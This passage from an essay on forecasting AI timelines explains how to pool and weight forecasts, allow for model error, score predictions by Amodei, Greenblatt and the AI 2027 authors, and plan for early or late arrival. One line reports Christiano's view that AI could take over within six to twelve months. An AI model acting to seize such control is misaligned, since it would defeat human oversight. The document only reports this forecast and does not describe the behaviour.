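An average date also doesn't show the chance of early arrival. The three sources average to 2043, but together they give a 19% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

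Todd made a related mistake with forecasts of AI's test scores. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend. He often forecast a result halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. When there are two distinct possibilities, the midpoint can be the least likely outcome. Giving each trend a 50% chance would have expressed the same uncertainty and included the fast outcome as a real possibility.

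### Setting the weights

Before choosing weights, a forecaster has to check that the forecasts are about the same event. Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic sceptics, who may expect very capable AI soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. Averaging a sceptic's 2045 for economic transformation with a programmer's 2028 for an automated coder would mix two different events. It would be better to add an estimated delay to the programmer's date first, or to ask the sceptic when they expect an automated coder.

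The forecasts should also assume the same conditions before they are combined. If A's 40% assumes that nobody slows AI down, allowing for a possible slowdown might reduce it to 32.5%, as in the earlier example. The equal linear pool for the first period would then drop from 19% to 16.5%.

The forecasts should also be about equally recent. Ord's estimate of 2038 predates METR's findings at Anthropic and the autumn's proofs, as do the answers that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. That panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact over the preceding nine months. A forecaster can adjust for an older forecast by estimating what its source would probably say today, or by giving it less weight.

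Company leaders see models before anyone else, but early dates help them raise money. How much weight their statements deserve depends on what they would have said if the evidence had been disappointing. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that a company is close to automating its research. She thinks its chief executive would announce a two-year date 90% of the time if the company were close, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The announcement should raise her estimate only to 27%. If an outside evaluator with the same access and no financial interest would give that date 90% of the time if the company were close and 15% of the time if it weren't, the evaluator's statement should raise her estimate from 20% to 60%.

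Company spending isn't a fully independent check on company forecasts. The firms that invest most are often those that predict the earliest dates, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the forecasts and the investment reinforce each other. A company may also build data centres because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever it believes about the date.

Independent forecasters have reputations to protect too. It is embarrassing for a writer known for an early scenario to move to a late date, or for a critic who has spent years calling AI overhyped to change sides. Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025, then moved them much earlier in 2026. These changes suggest that he isn't just defending an old position, though they don't make his current forecast right.

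Many forecasters can make the same error because they copy each other or share networks and incentives. In the example, if three more people adopt A's forecast and the forecaster counts all six sources equally, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 rises from 19% to 29.5% without any new evidence. As a rough correction, the forecaster can treat *n* sources as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Four sources with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent ones.

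Forecasts that copy one another can be hard to spot. Patel illustrated his timelines with a curve that Todd had already published, saying it more or less matched his own uncertainty. He had his own reasons for his view, so his agreement is some evidence, but less than a curve he had drawn independently would be. Similarly, an error in METR's report on Anthropic would make several of this November's early forecasts too early at once. Forecasters could help readers avoid counting the same opinion twice by publishing their views from both before and after deferring to others.

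Superforecasters have proved they can assign sensible probabilities, and AI researchers know the technology. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or subject knowledge matters more for predicting AGI. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved so far, which covered several subjects. On four AI benchmarks, however, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

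That supports giving some extra weight to people who know AI, but not much, because all four results reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Forecasters can also be right about next year's scores and still be wrong about what those scores imply. Short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks. In a separate survey of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later.

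Someone might choose the table's 50/30/20 weights if they trust A most because A has recent access, and C least because C's answers are old. These weights raise the early chance from 19% to 25%. Every ten points of weight moved from C to A adds 3.5 points to the early chance, so it matters little whether A deserves 50% or 53%. Equal weights would also be reasonable. The tournament gives a good reason to combine forecasts in some way, because the participants' median forecasts were more accurate than typical individual ones by about one standard deviation.

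### Allowing for mistakes in the model

A forecast based on a model needs an allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. In August, Lifland forecast a later date for the automated coder than his model gave, partly because of his experience with the earlier model behind *AI 2027*. That model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had forecast 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws he hadn't found. By August, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

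Lifland's other reason was that the model assumes training data improves in step with methods. He guessed that data would hold progress back a little where developers can't fully rely on AI to generate it.

Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He thought unknown problems should move the median later overall, though some considerations favored earlier dates. For example, the model's inputs dated from the previous December, and he had since come to expect more spending on AI.

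One way to get a cut like Halstead's is to assume an 80% chance that the model is roughly right and a 20% chance that it is badly wrong, and to use a vaguer forecast if it is wrong. Say the vaguer forecast gives a 20% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 40% by January 2035. The combined chance is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%, by 2030 and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%, by 2035. Halstead didn't derive his numbers this way, but anyone who wants to make a similar cut can ask whether these assumptions seem reasonable. With the same forecasts, someone who thought the model had an even chance of being badly wrong would get 45% for 2030.

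### When caution becomes a bias toward later dates

By November, Lifland's earlier caution looked less wise. He and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and it could presumably replace programmers too. If it arrives on time, the old model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder was too late, and his adjustment to 2030 increased the error. The 2027 date is still a forecast, so it is too early to say he was wrong to adjust. But an adjustment that seemed right in August could look like a mistake three months later, which is a reason not to make a habit of moving every result later.

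The most common way to overdo caution is probably to count the same doubt more than once. For example, a forecaster might start with a model that gives a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028. She takes off a quarter for unknown obstacles, leaving 30%. She averages this with a sceptic's 12%, which is low because of the same obstacles, and gets 21%. Then she takes off a fifth because people tend to exaggerate new technology, and ends at 17%. Each step seems modest, but together they remove more than half of the original probability. Averaging the model's 40% with the sceptic's 12% would have given 26%.

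Trends can also already reflect the effects of obstacles. Halstead thought that AI's unreliable reasoning and behaviour might delay the automated coder, but noted that these faults had already reduced how much AI speeds up programmers. The trend in that speedup therefore reflects them, and they justify a further delay only if they get harder to fix, or matter more, as other skills improve.

A similar question came up in Tsvi's debate with Abram, when another participant, Mateusz, compared the search for AI's missing abilities to whack-a-mole. He said an optimist can answer every obstacle a sceptic names but should still expect some that nobody has named. Abram replied that researchers who fail to give AI an ability can try again. On that view, unknown obstacles are a stronger reason to expect delays than to expect progress to stop. Abram also argued that AI could speed up research before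 overcoming every obstacle, and then help with the rest.

Forecasters can test an adjustment for unknown model errors by asking whether they would adjust a late date by as much. If a model's forecast is 2060, unknown errors could hide an earlier arrival as easily as a later one. Someone who accepts that forecast as it stands but adds five years to any forecast of 2029 isn't really allowing for error, and may be returning to a date that feels respectable. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions in which people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, though the data were limited.

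The allowance for model error also has to cover faster progress than the model predicts. Kokotajlo's August model, for instance, had put the chance of the speed-up that his group inferred from METR's estimates in November at less than 4%. Suppose a forecaster had given that model 80% of the weight and the other 20% to a looser model, which put the chance at 20%. Her combined chance would have been about 7%, so the speed-up would still have surprised her. But if she accepted METR's estimates, the looser model would now have more than half of the weight, and she would already have a forecast that allowed for much faster progress.

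## Scoring past predictions and revising a forecast

How much error a forecaster should allow for depends partly on how earlier forecasts turned out, and the predicted dates of several well-known ones have now passed. Company leaders mostly gave dates that were somewhat too early, while most other forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Amodei's short-range predictions

In 2023, Amodei predicted that a model could converse like an educated person within two or three years, and by then such models existed. But he deserves only a little credit, because GPT-4 already came close to this standard when he spoke. He also said "could", so he would not have been proved wrong if no such model had appeared.

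His prediction about programming was easier to test. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt judged in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, that the 90% prediction had not come true, though he found the picture complicated. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code was a little over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline. The share was also a poor measure of progress. In autumn 2025 AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, yet staff said it made them only 20–40% faster.

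In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Assuming that their predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months to come true would have worked well. Most other people expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

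The same forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they were right that it would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This distinction matters for any claim that the world will be different in two years.

Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the wait a leader predicts by a number between one and three. For Hassabis, who said two to three years in October 2026, this gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it holds for predictions about the next few years.

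### How Greenblatt made Anthropic's prediction checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations on AI policy. In a blog post about them, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but the document itself said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Greenblatt had to decide what probability the company meant, and assumed about 50%.

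He also had to turn "powerful AI", Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacenter, into something that people could check. He inferred that it should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with essentially no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields, once it has the background information;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

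If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The AI research test is the most useful of the three, because employees of AI companies should be able to tell fairly easily whether AI has passed it. The other two could take longer to settle, since AI might need time to learn each job.

Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance, which included some deference to people who predicted earlier dates. He thought it unlikely mainly because progress would have to be much faster than any trend he knew of. METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he guessed that the horizon on an AI company's own engineering tasks was about half as long. Automating research engineering would require AI to complete tasks that take people months.

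He didn't expect AI's help with research to close that gap in time. He estimated that even making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Getting from automated engineering to powerful AI might then take another one to four years. He thought the prediction would probably come true only with a breakthrough of a kind that comes about once a decade.

### Where the milestones stand

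Anthropic had named almost no intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt worked some out. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

| Due | Milestone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers are 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | Speed probably reached, task length doubtful |
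| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks | Speed probably reached by autumn, task length missed |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; most tasks that take many months | Speed possibly reached, task length missed by a wide margin |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects that are easy to check | Partly reached |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | Missed |
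| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The evidence on speed comes mainly from Anthropic. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers had sped up roughly tenfold, though METR's lower estimates of progress imply only about twofold. Redwood Research mentions one huge project, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that Claude had written almost entirely by itself by the spring.

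On ordinary research tasks, AI is much further behind the milestones. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, when the milestones called for them to complete most tasks that take many months. Anthropic's figures look better, as Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 Claude was succeeding on about 75% of harder, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months earlier. But in August, AI did only 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with high-level supervision or less.

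Greenblatt published his own forecast beside these milestones. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically managing tasks of nearly a day. He was about right on task length. His estimate of engineers' speed was probably much too low, and he had given only a 15% chance that they would be more than ten times as fast by now.

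He had also said he would raise his 6% to about 15% if, by June 2026, engineers were three times as fast and AI was usually completing tasks of several weeks. Only the first half of that condition has arguably come true, and only six months remain before the deadline. A chance of 5–10% still seems reasonable.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast events had moved compared with their scenario. If the scenario had a test score rising 30 points in a year and the score rose 15, they gave it a pace of 50%. They put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead of averaging by category gave 75%, but they considered that a worse guide.

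By August they had raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. New data accounted for some of the increase. They had also dropped some predictions that were no longer current, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, so the two figures cover different sets of predictions.

The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, these events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, they would run from about March 2027 to May 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned that slower growth in computing power and research staff would delay the later steps, unless AI's own research made up for it.

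The scenario's biggest numerical error was about public attention. The opinion survey it used showed no increase in concern about AI, although AI had clearly become a bigger topic. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and give them priority for chips, but there was no sign of this. AI companies' security was also weaker than the scenario assumed.

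AI 2027 did better on the automation of coding in early 2026 and on the best Chinese models being roughly six months behind. Its revenue forecast was too low. According to Todd, it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The most important measure, how much AI speeds up research, changed completely during the year. In February, the group estimated that the speed-up was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. An average over many predictions did not predict this change, because most of them were about things like benchmark scores and data centres. The overall pace is a fair summary of events so far, but the scenario's later dates depend mostly on how much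 AI speeds up research.

### What one missed date shows

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2028, another gives 5%, and it doesn't arrive. The first had given that outcome an 80% chance and the second 95%, so it favours the second only slightly. Someone who began by trusting them equally should now give the first forecaster 46% of the weight and the second 54%. It would be a mistake to call the first forecast refuted, though the same outcome would count heavily against a forecast of 90%.

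A missed 50% forecast counts for more. If Anthropic meant 50% and powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, someone who trusted Anthropic and Greenblatt equally at the start should cut Anthropic's weight from 50% to about 35%. That is a substantial drop, but it is far from proof that the company can't forecast.

Scoring a single forecast can favor the less accurate forecaster. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04 and one who gave it 5% scores 0.0025. If the true chance was 20%, the 5% forecaster would get the better score four times out of five. But when the event did happen, she would score 0.90 against 0.64, so her average would be worse, at 0.18 against 0.16.

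It takes many forecasts to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose we start by giving them equal weight, and one gives each of ten unrelated events a 20% chance while the other gives each 5%. If none of the events happen, the first forecaster's share of the weight falls from 50% to 15%. Ten people who each give AGI a 20% chance by 2028 provide only one such test, because they are all predicting the same event. Milestones like Greenblatt's are useful because they test a view several times before the final date.

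### How forecasts moved from 2025 to 2026

Greenblatt's own forecast went down and then up again. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut this to about 15%. He had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might lead to time horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was only about two and a quarter hours.

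By April 2026 he had raised his estimate to just under 30%, because of the new models and his own tests on large software projects. A footnote gives the more precise figure of perhaps 26%, which is almost exactly where he had started, since he had first halved the odds and then doubled them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025, as the AI Futures Project explained in January, and then to earlier dates in 2026. Their medians for the automated coder changed as follows.

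| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Probably by the end of 2027 | Probably by the end of 2027 |

The last row is an inference, since in November Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher, which could presumably replace programmers too. They revised their forecast in April mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to company researchers who were still predicting early dates.

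General opinion changed faster than these forecasts. In October 2025 many people thought AI had stalled. GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend but seemed like a flop, and agents were too unreliable for most uses. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5, and in December tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave it to work alone on substantial projects. Wiblin had just finished a video on why experts' forecast dates were getting later, and he thinks it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

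Epoch AI's index of capabilities had risen steadily throughout, so someone who followed it would have had little reason to become gloomy in October or excited in December. But the index didn't show when agents would become reliable enough to be worth using, and that timing was new information. In July, Wiblin counted five developments in 2026 that favoured earlier dates and one, AI's continued weakness at messy work, that favoured later dates.

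### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic caused the largest revisions of the year. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November all the forecasters in his group thought one was likely in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

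The report also bears on a question Wiblin left open in July. Claude Mythos Preview had brought roughly six months of progress in three, but progress then seemed to return to its old rate. Wiblin suggested that Anthropic had got a single jump from training a much larger model, perhaps five times the size of the last. Mowshowitz argues that this explanation still fits the public models but fails once the unreleased models METR studied are included.

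In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are moving too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but more thought and new evidence made him less comfortable with that position. His main objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually doubt the next step, in which AI masters other fields, because it may have to collect data there first. He also suspects that Anthropic progressed faster partly because it had more computing power for experiments.

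Davidson makes a similar distinction but draws a different conclusion. He treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Tadepalli is right that a forecaster should revise her estimate of each step separately. Suppose the report leads her to raise her estimate of the chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 from 30% to 46%, but she still puts the chance that AI then masters other fields within a year at 40%. Her estimate of the chance that both happen rises only from 12% to about 18%.

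### Why a sound forecaster can't predict her next move

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to the fast world described earlier and 70% to the slow one. An evaluator is about to inspect an AI company, and the forecaster thinks the chance that it will find progress has doubled is 60% in the fast world and 30% in the slow one. If the evaluator does find this, her probability for the fast world rises from 30% to 46%, because the finding is twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one.

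If the evaluator finds this, the fast world contributes 0.30 × 60%, or 18 percentage points, and the slow world contributes 0.70 × 30%, or 21 points. The probability of the fast world therefore rises from 30% to 18/39, or 46%, and its odds double from 3:7 to 6:7. With the yearly hazards used earlier, her probability of arrival in the next year rises from about 11% to about 15%.

If the evaluator finds no doubling, the fast world accounts for 12 points and the slow world for 49, so the fast world's share falls to about 20%. Before the inspection, she gave a 39% chance to finding a doubling and 61% to finding none. The average of her two possible new estimates, weighted by these chances, is 0.39 × 46% + 0.61 × 20%, or 30%, the same as her original estimate.

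This is true of any coherent forecast. If she expected her probability to be higher on average next month, she would already have a reason to raise it today. Her chances of moving up and down need not be equal. Here she will probably move down, but by less than she would move up.

Greenblatt relied on this in late 2025, when he wrote that the outcome he thought most likely for 2026 would move his dates slightly later. That was consistent with the rule because he also saw some chance of moving them much earlier, which he later did. The rule applies only to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival by the end of 2028. A median date can drift predictably later as years pass without arrival.

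Several revisions in the same direction can mean that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to new evidence, but they can also be luck. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier three times in 2026, but his revisions in 2025 had moved it later, so the three moves are only weak evidence that he was reacting too slowly.

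Mowshowitz argues more convincingly that much of the news in METR's report was already public. About six weeks earlier, in the documents it published with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its staff had long been describing fast progress. He thinks people who changed their forecasts a lot in November were mostly correcting an earlier mistake. That seems partly right, although a company's statement about itself deserves less weight than an outside evaluator's.

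The long record of surveys is more worrying than any one person's revisions, because the forecasts of AI researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users have all moved mostly towards earlier dates for several years. A forecaster who sees this pattern in her own record should ask what she will probably believe in a year and why she doesn't believe it now. But she shouldn't add a fixed correction to every forecast, because she could keep moving her dates earlier after the evidence had stopped supporting it.

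A forecaster who keeps lowering an estimate and then raising it again is probably reacting to noise. A reader asked Greenblatt whether he had made too much of GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap instead of as capable as possible. His later return to about 26% suggests that he had, though one reversal could easily be chance.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The best evidence for revising a forecast comes from events that people with short and long forecasts predict differently. Another high score in mathematics or programming would hardly help, because both groups expect it.

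| Observation | Favours early dates | Favours late dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the pace of progress, measured by outside evaluators | Well above 2x by late 2027, at more than one company | Still about 2x or lower |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | About 87% success by December 2027 | Below about 65%, on tasks no harder than today's |
| Research judgment | AI often improves on directions that researchers thought they had chosen well | AI still mostly catches obvious mistakes |
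| Messy work | An AI-run shop or café makes a steady profit | Code and mathematics improve, but the businesses keep losing money |
| Progress after the next very large training run | Stays fast after the first jump | Returns to its old rate |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | About $300 billion a year by late 2027 | Below about $200 billion |

The 87% comes from extending a short trend. The odds of success on those tasks almost tripled in the seven months to October 2026, and two more increases like that would bring the success rate to 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December. The $300 billion is what revenue would be if it tripled from about $100 billion, as it has in slower years. Both numbers are approximate thresholds, and revenue is the weakest of these signs because useful products don't require AI that can replace researchers.

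Messy work and research judgment deserve the most attention. For research judgment, when Anthropic's researchers thought a direction was good, Mythos suggested something better in 20% of cases. If that share rose to 50%, one of the main reasons for expecting a long wait would be much weaker. Outsiders would also learn a lot if AI companies published experiments on how much training on checkable tasks improves other work.

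Anthropic may soon announce that it has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, its safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. An announcement would therefore add little to METR's report. A statement that progress had fallen below the threshold would be more informative.

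Several predictions also have dates attached:

- **February 2027.** This is the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's main model, once the group keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate of AI's effect. Nothing by summer would be mild evidence against this version of the model.
- **July 2027.** Anthropic's prediction falls due. Most forecasters expect it to fail, so a failure should change little, while a success would be decisive.
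- **December 2027.** Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by then. If "probably" means 60% and a sceptic gives 10%, its absence would reduce their share of the weight from half to about 31%.
- **March 2028.** OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which outside evaluators would need to confirm.
- **December 2028.** Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by then.

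Some of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A forecaster who wants to learn from whether they come true should therefore write down now what she would count as a serious slowdown. She should also record how likely each result would be under the early view and under the late view, because once she knows the result, she will find it hard to remember how surprising it would have seemed.

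## Planning when both early and late arrival are plausible

If a forecaster plans to be ready just before her median year, she has a 50% chance of being too late. If someone with Ord's median of 2038 started a twelve-year programme now, there would be about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive before the programme was half finished.

Choosing a different year to plan around only changes the odds that AI arrives before or after it. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 30%. He calls this very simplistic, and says that in theory people should weigh what a plan would achieve for each possible arrival date.

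The date also affects what kind of plan would work. Ord's essay for Forethought compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028 America would probably have the same president, and the same companies would lead. By 2035 an investment crash might have ruined some of those companies, China might have invaded Taiwan or learned to make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have made strict AI laws popular. Winning over the current heads of those companies makes sense for 2028 but could be useless by 2035.

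### Why uncertainty doesn't justify waiting

Ord worries that a government minister who hears that experts can't rule out any date from next year to the 2050s will pick a convenient one. He compares the minister to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting within a year. The mayor carries on as usual, because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

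In the interview that 80000_Hours summarised, he said the town would do better to write an evacuation plan now, in case the eruption comes within a year, and also to start on earthworks to divert the lava. The earthworks would take longer, but if the town didn't start them now, it would waste the extra time that a late eruption would give it.

Ord thinks waiting for certainty is also a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI arrives, when only blunt and hurried responses will be possible. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasts substantially this autumn. But a year's warning helps only with preparations that take less than a year, so slower ones need to begin before the warning comes.

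### Reasons to give early arrival extra weight

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. This preparation is also more concrete, since people already know which companies and methods would probably be involved.

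Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this argument into a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it raises the chance of solving it by about the same amount. An extra year of work is therefore worth less if the problem will eventually receive a lot of other work.

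In his model, the value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work is the product of three ratios. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them, and their median answers were:

- 0.22 for the probability of early arrival divided by that of late arrival;
- 1.5 for how much better today's work would fit the early problem;
- 10 for how much more work the late problem would receive in total.

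The product is 3.3, so early-focused work came out about three times as valuable even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. But this result depends heavily on the last ratio, which was estimated at anywhere from 1.4 to 30, giving products from about 0.5 to 10. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, where work done today attracts more people to the field, late-focused work was about one and a half times as valuable as early-focused work. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

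The danger of early arrival is another reason to focus on it, as long as people can still do something about that danger. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and would bring a 30% risk of catastrophe, while late arrival would bring a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival 4, so 60% of the total risk comes from the less likely case. Delaney makes this argument, but also argues that someone who thinks early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may achieve more by preparing for late arrival, where the outcome is still open.

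### What Greenblatt and Ord disagree about

Greenblatt commented on Ord's essay, agreeing that forecasts should span a wide range of dates. But he thought that most people working on AI risk, or at least most of the best ones, should focus on early arrival.

He gave several reasons besides the small number of people now working on it. Plans are easier to aim when less has changed since they were made. Early arrival is riskier, and he thinks most measures achieve more in riskier situations. He also expects people to think more clearly about a near, concrete problem than a distant one. Finally, work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, but the reverse is less true.

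His probabilities were also higher than Ord's. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and said that deferring to other experts hardly changed these numbers. Ord's 20% chance within five years is for transformative AI, which on most views would come later, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to.

The objection Greenblatt found most persuasive concerns work to make a good future better rather than prevent a catastrophe. If such work deserves a large share of effort and achieves more when AI comes late, more people should plan for late arrival. He was inclined to reject both premises but was very unsure. Another reader doubted that planning for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead.

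In the July interview, Ord rejected the blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two. He accepts that work focused on early arrival has special advantages, but he said slow projects can compound. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so given his probabilities, it keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. Even a project that loses half its value because AI might come early can be the best choice if its effect would otherwise be ten times that of the alternatives.

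Suppose a quick project does one unit of good if AI comes late and three if it comes early. With a 20% chance of early arrival, its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units. To match that, a slow project that is worthless if AI comes early must do at least 1.75 units of good if AI comes late. With a 50% chance of early arrival, the slow project must do at least 4. A tenfold effect is therefore enough to justify the slow project on either man's probabilities.

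But few slow projects succeed as well as Giving What We Can did. A founder with a one-in-five chance of a tenfold effect, and otherwise no effect, can expect only 2 units if AI arrives late. That is enough to favor the slow project if the chance of early arrival is 20%, but far too little if it is 50%. The disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt therefore matters most for good but unexceptional slow projects. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

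A slow project may also keep more of its value after early arrival than this calculation assumes. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand unfinished research to capable AI systems, which might then complete it. If a slow project kept a quarter of its value in the early case, the effect it needs at a 50% chance of early arrival would drop from 4 units to 3.2.

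Ord also suspects that people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. 80,000 Hours said something similar about itself when it decided to concentrate on AI, acknowledging that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. But Ord isn't sure about the field as a whole, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. A reader of his essay disagreed, saying that researchers working on problems other than controlling AI almost never consider how to solve them quickly. Nobody seems to have counted, so both claims are impressions. Ord is more confident that governments make the opposite mistake, which he considers more serious.

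### How much effort to put into early arrival

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early. Suppose also that work aimed at early arrival would do three times as much good if AI came early as work aimed at late arrival would do if AI came late. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the expected value and the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case's share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. The table shows how that share changes with the effectiveness ratio and the chance of early arrival.

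| Effectiveness of early-focused effort, relative to late-focused | Early share at a 10% chance | At a 20% chance | At a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| Equal | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 times | 18% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 times | 25% | 43% | 75% |
| 4 times | 31% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 times | 53% | 71% | 91% |

These shares are not necessarily the best way to divide a budget. If every hour of work were as useful as the one before, a planner with a 20% chance of early arrival and a ratio of three should put everything into late arrival, because 0.8 is more than 3 × 0.2. A small change in her guess, such as raising the ratio from three to five, would move the whole budget to early arrival.

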